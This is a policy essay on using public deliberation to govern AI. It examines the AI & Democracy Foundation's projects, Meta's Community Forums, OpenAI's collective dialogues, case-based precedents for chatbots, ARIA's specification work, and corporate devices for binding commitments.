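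Better tools may matter less than this approach implies. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Weinberg (2026) argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that the obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Public bodies lack staff who understand AI, and no international certification covers AI tools for deliberation, although election technology has monitoring norms. Weinberg would put near-term money into standards, staff and publicly governed platforms. The argument is right about the card's delegation dimensions, because no software can make a chief executive keep a promise. But it overrates existing tools on process quality, as the Habermas Machine's card shows.

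### What the foundation has done about the gaps

The best-documented effort is a set of grants made through Metagov in 2024 with money from the Mina Foundation. Ovadya started the program as its founding research director. Metagov's *Request for Proposals* set a planned total of $200,000, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000, for open-source deliberation tools. Metagov counts 21 teams, an average of about $9,500 per team if all the money was paid out.

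Every team had to let users export their data in a common file format, so that an organizer could collect opinions in one tool and draft rules from them in another without relying on a single vendor for the whole process. The teams demonstrated their exports in October 2024, then started on a harder problem, a shared vocabulary that lets tools interpret one another's data. They built a prototype spanning several tools in October 2025, and Metagov reports that two outside organizations, StartinBlox and Open Source Politics, have built the vocabulary into a system of their own. More than thirty teams and individuals now take part. Work on facilitation instructions that AI systems can read has paused while its leaders look for funding. The grants were small but seem to have started something lasting, though Metagov has not reported in its updates that any authority has made a binding decision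 with the connected tools.

The DelibTech Network connects people who build such tools with people who run assemblies. The foundation coordinates it with DemocracyNext, a research institute whose founder, Claudia Chwalisz, previously led the OECD's work on citizen participation. The network launched on September 23, 2025, and met in person for the first time three weeks later to look for gaps in the field and map uses of the technology. A second online meeting followed in February 2026, according to the two organizations' invitation to new members, *The Deliberation & Technology (DelibTech) Network*. DemocracyNext now says the network holds online calls every month or two. Discussions follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

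Membership is by invitation and has grown from 44 in that document to 49 on DemocracyNext's page. Members include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, so facilitators can talk directly to companies that might one day commission them. Only four of the 49 are listed as based even partly outside Europe, North America and Australia, and the organizers say they want a wider spread. They have a small amount of seed money and are looking for more. The network is hard to judge from outside because it meets in private, but so far its value probably lies mostly in the contacts its members have made.

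The foundation describes three other efforts but gives no figures for their use. Its Deliberative Tools Access Program helps organizations and independent researchers get deliberation software to experiment with. The foundation also coordinates small groups of experienced facilitators who exchange methods and identify missing tools. Its procurement guide consists of a sample brief to give the outside provider and an example guide that takes an organization's own staff through commissioning a deliberation.

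The guide addresses a problem that Weinberg describes in detail. A public body with few technical staff writes a vague specification, which the vendor interprets loosely. The contract includes accountability terms that nobody can enforce, and the body often waives its right to audit the software. A good brief could prevent some of this, but only if the body has someone who can tell whether the vendor has met it.

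### Does AI improve deliberation?

Much of this work assumes that AI can make deliberation better as well as cheaper. Some of the strongest evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes group statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people discussed social and political questions in small groups. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and groups were less divided afterward. Results were similar in an online assembly that matched the British population.

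A score of 56 to 44 is a modest win for the machine, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professional facilitators. But a machine that only equaled them would still be useful, because it can serve thousands of groups at once. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024. The larger doubt is whether the result holds for a panel with real power. The experiments tested whether people would endorse a statement, which is very different from writing a rule that a company must follow.

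Another risk, in large consultations, is that an AI summary will obscure minority views. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise concerns about its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. An AI summary could represent the other 98% faithfully and still fold those 200 into a vague category such as "community impact". Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements from the Habermas Machine did incorporate dissenting views. The rounds of criticism may explain the difference, since participants can object if a statement omits their point. Weinberg recommends a similar check for mass consultations, in which organizers return AI summaries to participants for correction before any decision-maker sees them. He would also bar any tool that preserves minority views less well than human summarizers do in independent tests.

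Correction only works if participants can still think the issue through for themselves. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) worry that AI will erode that ability. They identify seven "muscles" that deliberation exercises, including reasoning, dialogue and self-reflection, and argue that these weaken without use. When an assembly has a language model sort its transcripts into themes, members skip the work of making sense of their own discussion. Some practitioners compare the result to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they said.

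The evidence for such a loss mostly concerns people working alone. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a line from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This is a small study of essay writing, and remembering a sentence is not the same as reasoning well. Still, a panel member who lets a chatbot write a contribution is in much the same position and would have trouble defending it if someone objected.

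Chwalisz and colleagues reply that the effect depends on how an assembly uses AI. They borrow a distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer between tools that leave people with a skill after they stop using them, like an abacus, and tools that replace the skill. Translation and transcription take almost nothing away from participants. A first-pass summary takes away a little, but members can question and revise it. Software that makes sense of the discussion for them, or spares them from meeting people who disagree, removes the deliberation. By this standard, the Habermas Machine replaces deliberation, since it finds agreement between people who never speak to one another.

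A better example is Cartographer, a tool from the company Plural Reality that assemblies in Japan have used. After an expert speaks, each member answers the software's questions about what they think and what they don't yet understand. The members at each table then look at everyone's answers together before the conversation starts, which also makes it harder for the most confident person to dominate. Chwalisz and colleagues report no trial that compares members' reasoning with and without the tool, and they acknowledge that for many technologies they have to argue from first principles.

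There is a case for caring less about how much a process develops its members' abilities. A rule on AI persuasion could affect hundreds of millions of people, while a panel trains perhaps a hundred. If software led those hundred to a much better rule, most people outside the panel would accept that the members had learned less. Chwalisz and colleagues call this kind of trade-off a hard case and offer no general answer. They hypothesize that exercising members' abilities also makes decisions better and more legitimate.

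At L1, company staff can catch a mistake introduced by an AI summary, but at L3 the members themselves have to notice that the draft is not what they meant. An authority considering a binding process could easily test whether members can do this by switching off the software for the final session and asking them to explain and defend their rule.

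## How to bring deliberation into AI companies and AI systems

The AI & Democracy Foundation says it has supported Meta and OpenAI in piloting deliberation, but it doesn't describe that support. Much of the work at both companies was done before the foundation began operating in 2024. Both companies learned what people thought about AI, but neither promised to do what those people said.

### Meta's Community Forums

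Meta lists six Community Forums since 2022, including a small pilot.

| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality | More than 6,300 | 32 countries |
| October 2023 | Principles for how generative AI deals with users | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
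| October 2024 | Personalized AI agents and how people interact with them | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| November 2025 | What AI agents are for (industry-wide) | 503 | India, United States |
| November 2025 | Privacy and rules for wearable devices | 550 | India, United States |

The forums use deliberative polling, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs for Meta. A representative sample fills in a survey and reads briefing material. Participants then talk in online groups of eight to ten, moderated by software, and question a panel of experts. Afterward they take a second survey, and the organizers compare the two. Participants don't write rules together, so Meta receives percentages and a list of themes, which its staff would have to turn into policy.

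After deliberating in 2023, most participants thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to use past conversations to improve its answers, and to seem human, as long as people knew about it. Views shifted by as much as 20.5% on some questions, according to Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. The 2024 participants also liked agents that remember earlier conversations, if users have some control. They preferred agents that are tailored to their culture and human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

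These answers suit a company that sells personalized assistants, and the questions may have contributed to them. One of the two questions in 2024 was "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?", which assumes that agents should provide such experiences.

Meta names only one product change that came out of a forum. It says the virtual reality forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform. It names none from the AI forums. Before the 2023 forum, Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) said the company hoped the results would inform its own models. Afterward, Broxmeyer wrote that teams were reviewing the findings because they could help plan future work. Stanford then announced that Meta would disclose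 more about how it acts on results. However, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, reports findings but no decisions. Meta says that effects can take time and spread over many decisions. Still, it has good reason to publicize a good example of an AI forum changing a product, so there probably isn't one yet.

Meta and Stanford do not mention Ovadya or the foundation in their accounts of the forums. The first three forums took place before the foundation was operating, so any help with them came from Ovadya personally.

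### OpenAI's grants and collective dialogues

OpenAI's 2023 program "Democratic inputs to AI" funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to prototype processes for public input. Ovadya sat on the program's advisory committee, as Democracy Technologies reported that year, and also advised one of the teams on designing and running its process. That team used software from Remesh and included Remesh's Andrew Konya, who now works at the foundation.

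Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe how they wrote guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. They ran the same five steps for each subject:

1. **Learn what people think.** A sample of 250 to 300 Americans learned about the issue on Remesh, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers.
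2. **Write a draft.** Software picked out answers by bridging across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned them into clauses, and the facilitators chose which to keep.
3. **Ask experts.** Doctors, UN staff and others pointed out gaps and unclear wording, and the facilitators revised the draft.
4. **Ask the public again.** Another 250 to 300 people criticized the draft and gave reasons for and against it. The facilitators revised it again and collected the most popular reasons on each side.
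5. **Vote.** A new sample of 1,000 people read the policy and those reasons, then voted on each clause and on the whole.

Participants can't read hundreds of answers to every question. If 273 people each wrote one answer, having everyone vote on every answer would take about 74,000 votes for that question alone, and a whole run of the process collected just under 100,000. So in the early steps the software estimates how each person would have voted on the answers they didn't see. In the final step people vote on the policy directly.

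Overall support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. In the least favorable demographic group, it was 70%, 72% and 75%. Each run took about two weeks, and recruiting participants cost between $9,500 and $12,000. Even with staff and software added, a run is probably far cheaper than a citizens' assembly, which Konya and colleagues say can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

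The vaccine result is impressive given how divided Americans are on the subject. But the team didn't ask anyone to vote on a rival policy, and one written by a company's own staff might have done as well. People also agree readily with proposals, even conflicting ones. In one dialogue on vaccines, an estimated 55% agreed that the AI should lay out the arguments on each side, and 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic altogether, so at least a tenth of the group must have agreed with both. Somebody has to choose between such answers, and here it was often the facilitators, whose influence Konya and colleagues list among the limitations.

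They also concede that a rule often needs more precise wording before anyone can apply it. One medical clause, which 72% supported, bars the AI from suggesting that a user may be dying except in an emergency. If a user whose doctor has diagnosed terminal cancer asks how long people with that diagnosis usually live, the clause, read literally, forbids an honest answer. Most of the people who voted for it would probably not want the AI to withhold that answer.

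### What the companies have done since

OpenAI has continued to ask for opinions. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out intended behavior, found that the two largely agreed, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. Meta has not shown that its AI forums led to a comparable change. But OpenAI decided which edits to make, so the survey was still advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in more feedback of this kind.

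The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who also advised the 2023 grant program, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, she urged OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to consult the public on a far larger scale, and did not credit any of them with having handed a decision to the public. As of late 2026, no AI company appears to have given the public more than an advisory role in how its models behave.

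### Judging cases instead of writing rules

Another of OpenAI's ten grants went to a University of Washington team with a possible remedy for clauses like the one on dying. Courts in common-law countries work out what a general rule means by deciding particular cases, which then guide later decisions. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed that the public do something similar for AI by judging how a chatbot should respond in specific situations. These judgments would serve as precedents alongside the chatbot's written principles.

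The team started with legal advice and collected 33 requests for it, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data wants a legal strategy. In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who considered five ways a chatbot might respond: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice, or a follow-up question. The experts explained which facts would change their view. For the game company, these included where it operates and whether children play its games.

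The workshops produced 28 such factors, according to *Case Repositories*, the team's poster by Feng, Chen and colleagues. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each case by changing one factor at a time. In one version the game's advertisers collect no data, and in another they collect data and share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate each response is, and how likely it is to harm them or someone else who asks the same question.

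Three variants of every case on every factor would make 2,772 cases (33 × 28 × 3), each with five responses to rate. Many combinations would make no sense, but rating even a tenth of them would take a panel weeks. The team therefore used crowd workers, who rate cases alone. This removes the deliberation, and panel members might judge the hard cases differently after hearing one another's reasons.

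The list of factors is the main finding so far. The University of Washington project site still lists results from a pilot of the public ratings as forthcoming, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* reports that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. The planned method is to find the precedents closest to a new request and turn them into instructions for the answer. Deciding which precedents are closest is difficult. For example, a panel may have approved a frank answer for the cancer patient. A request from the patient's twelve-year-old daughter would look very similar, but most people would want a different response. The experts' factors could help because they identify which differences matter.

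*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a system of "AI Courts" to gather and debate precedents. It argues that the resulting AI case law is better suited to training new models than to governing those already in use, because people need time to do this work. Making a precedent does take time, but software can look one up instantly, so a repository of precedents could also guide models already in use.

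The AI & Democracy Foundation now has a project called Case Law for AI, which explores whether cases are a better way to connect public deliberation to a model, both in training and when it answers. Quan Ze Chen, who co-wrote the original paper, has joined the foundation's team. The original work predates the foundation, though the paper acknowledges discussions with Ovadya. The foundation's additions so far are Chen and the emphasis on deliberation; it lists no new repository or experiment.

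### Turning a judgment into a formal requirement

Unlike precedents, which leave a model room to interpret, a formal specification states a requirement precisely enough for software to check. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program originally set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would check the behavior of other AI agents against a mathematical model of the world and a set of safety specifications. Somebody has to decide what those specifications require. In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for work on this and related social questions, and it funded a project by Ovadya's team called "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure".

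A panel on software that balances an electricity grid, one of the uses ARIA had in mind, might conclude that hospitals should not lose power except in an emergency. Engineers would then have to decide whether a dialysis clinic counts as a hospital, how many seconds without power are too many, and what counts as an emergency. They would also need to set an acceptable probability of failure, since no grid is completely reliable. Each choice affects who bears the risk, so engineers who make these choices alone are making part of the panel's decision.

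Asking the panel for numbers doesn't entirely solve this. ARIA suggested using societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to set how often accidents of different sizes may occur. A panel might accept an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, and one that kills a hundred once in 100,000 years. A panel that cared only about the average number of deaths would accept the larger accident once in 10,000 years, so this panel has treated one large accident as much worse than ten small ones. Members may well believe that, but they could easily choose those numbers without noticing the implication.

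A mathematical proof can show that software meets its specification, within the engineers' model of the world, but not that the specification matches what the panel meant. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating human intent into requirements a machine can check is not yet a mature engineering discipline. One partial remedy would be to combine the foundation's two projects. The panel would judge a set of concrete cases as well as state its principle, and engineers would check whether the formal rule gives the same answers. If the rule allowed a blackout that the panel had called unacceptable, the engineers would have to rewrite it.

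The foundation lists no specification, completed deliberation or other output from the project. ARIA planned for the work to start in March 2025 and last up to 18 months, until about September 2026. The program has since shifted its focus to tools for verifying software and their use in cybersecurity, and ARIA no longer mentions the social strand on the program's main page. ARIA said contracts in the area that included the strand would not change, so Ovadya's team probably kept its funding, but the program now has much less obvious use for the project's result.

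The project is also slightly at odds with how the foundation describes itself. In its answers to common questions, it says it does not "primarily" design or implement deliberations, but in the ARIA project it says it designs them and coordinates their implementation. "Primarily" allows for exceptions, and a new kind of deliberation may need an experienced designer. But because the foundation also wrote the Democratic System Card, somebody else should fill one in for this process.

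### What could bind a company

ARIA also funds the foundation's work on building democratic accountability into the structure of AI organizations. In its call for proposals, ARIA sought decision procedures that these organizations could adopt through their bylaws, starting with a research organization it planned to support. ARIA has since moved away from that plan, so the work has probably lost its most likely first user.

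The foundation's long-term aim is for AI companies to commit irrevocably to involving the public in high-stakes decisions. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that can run a persuasion campaign on its own until a panel of members of the public has met. It could make this commitment in several ways, some much stronger than others.

| Device | What gives it force | What could undo it |
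|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Mostly the company's reputation | A new chief executive, or a bad quarter |
| Bylaw | Directors must follow it | A vote of the shareholders, and often of the board alone |
| Provision in the corporate charter | Shareholders normally have to approve any change | A large enough majority of them |
| Contract with an outside body | A court can award damages or order compliance | Both parties agree to end it, or the company pays to break it |
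| Special share held by an independent trust | The trust can veto a repeal | Friendly trustees, or a transfer of the models to another company |
| Law or license condition | A regulator can fine the company or stop a release | The legislature changes the law |

The special share is close to what the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends, which is to use company structure and outside entities to lock in an organization's values. The share is probably the strongest device a company can adopt by itself, but a court might refuse to enforce an arrangement that takes too much judgment away from the directors. None of the private devices is strictly irrevocable, and although a law can also be repealed, the company can't do that itself.

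The wording of a commitment matters as much as the device that makes it binding. A company could irrevocably commit to holding deliberations and still be free to ignore their results. The event that triggers a deliberation should also be visible to outsiders. They can easily spot a public release, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without anyone outside knowing.

A commitment that nobody can change also has a drawback, because it can't adapt. The foundation itself lists the capacity to adapt among the building blocks of democracy, for cases where somebody captures an institution or events make it irrelevant. It would be better to let the company propose changes but require a fresh panel, or the trust, to approve them.

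### Legitimacy without power

Companies have a reason to like deliberation that doesn't bind them, because it makes their decisions look more democratic without requiring them to change much. Chwalisz, the foundation's partner in the DelibTech Network, made this point in a speech in Brussels. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she said that companies set the agenda and often keep key questions off it, that public input isn't binding, and that the processes fall short of established standards. She asked whether deliberation that a company commissions about itself can ever be real oversight, or is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. She still regards the experiments as useful building blocks.

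The Odyssean Institute is harsher in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It describes OpenAI's program as looking like "market research masquerading as a public good", with no connection to the company's decisions about what to release. It also complains that Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution produced principles such as "AI should be more convenient", which suggests that participants had too little context. The institute has a rival process to promote, but its complaint about context is fair. The comparison with market research fits OpenAI's 2025 survey better than the work of Konya and colleagues, whose participants learned about an issue and revised a policy.

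In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal go further and argue that companies lack the right kind of authority to democratize global AI governance, though they may strengthen accountability and transparency. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* suggests letting outsiders contest a company's decisions. That would help with Chwalisz's first complaint, because they could challenge a decision without waiting for the company to ask them about it.

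The foundation replies that an imperfect pilot can lead to something better. In *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels (2024)*, another version of the paper on the levels, Ovadya and colleagues describe Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as initial steps in a promising direction. They offer the levels partly so that outsiders can tell how far a company has really gone. The levels are a good answer to the charge of deception, since a company that has to label its forum L1 can't easily pass it off as self-government.

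It is a weaker answer to the criticism that deliberation will lead to nothing. Three years after the first AI pilots, Meta and OpenAI still treat public deliberation as advisory, and Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution without a public process. Landemore says Anthropic has the proof of concept but lacks the will to use it. Better methods won't create that will, but a law or pressure from staff and customers might.

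Participants in Meta's panel accepted that a chatbot may remember their conversations to give better answers. Meta could answer its critics by asking another panel a single question, whether it may use those memories to sell advertising, and promising before the panel meets to adopt its decision.
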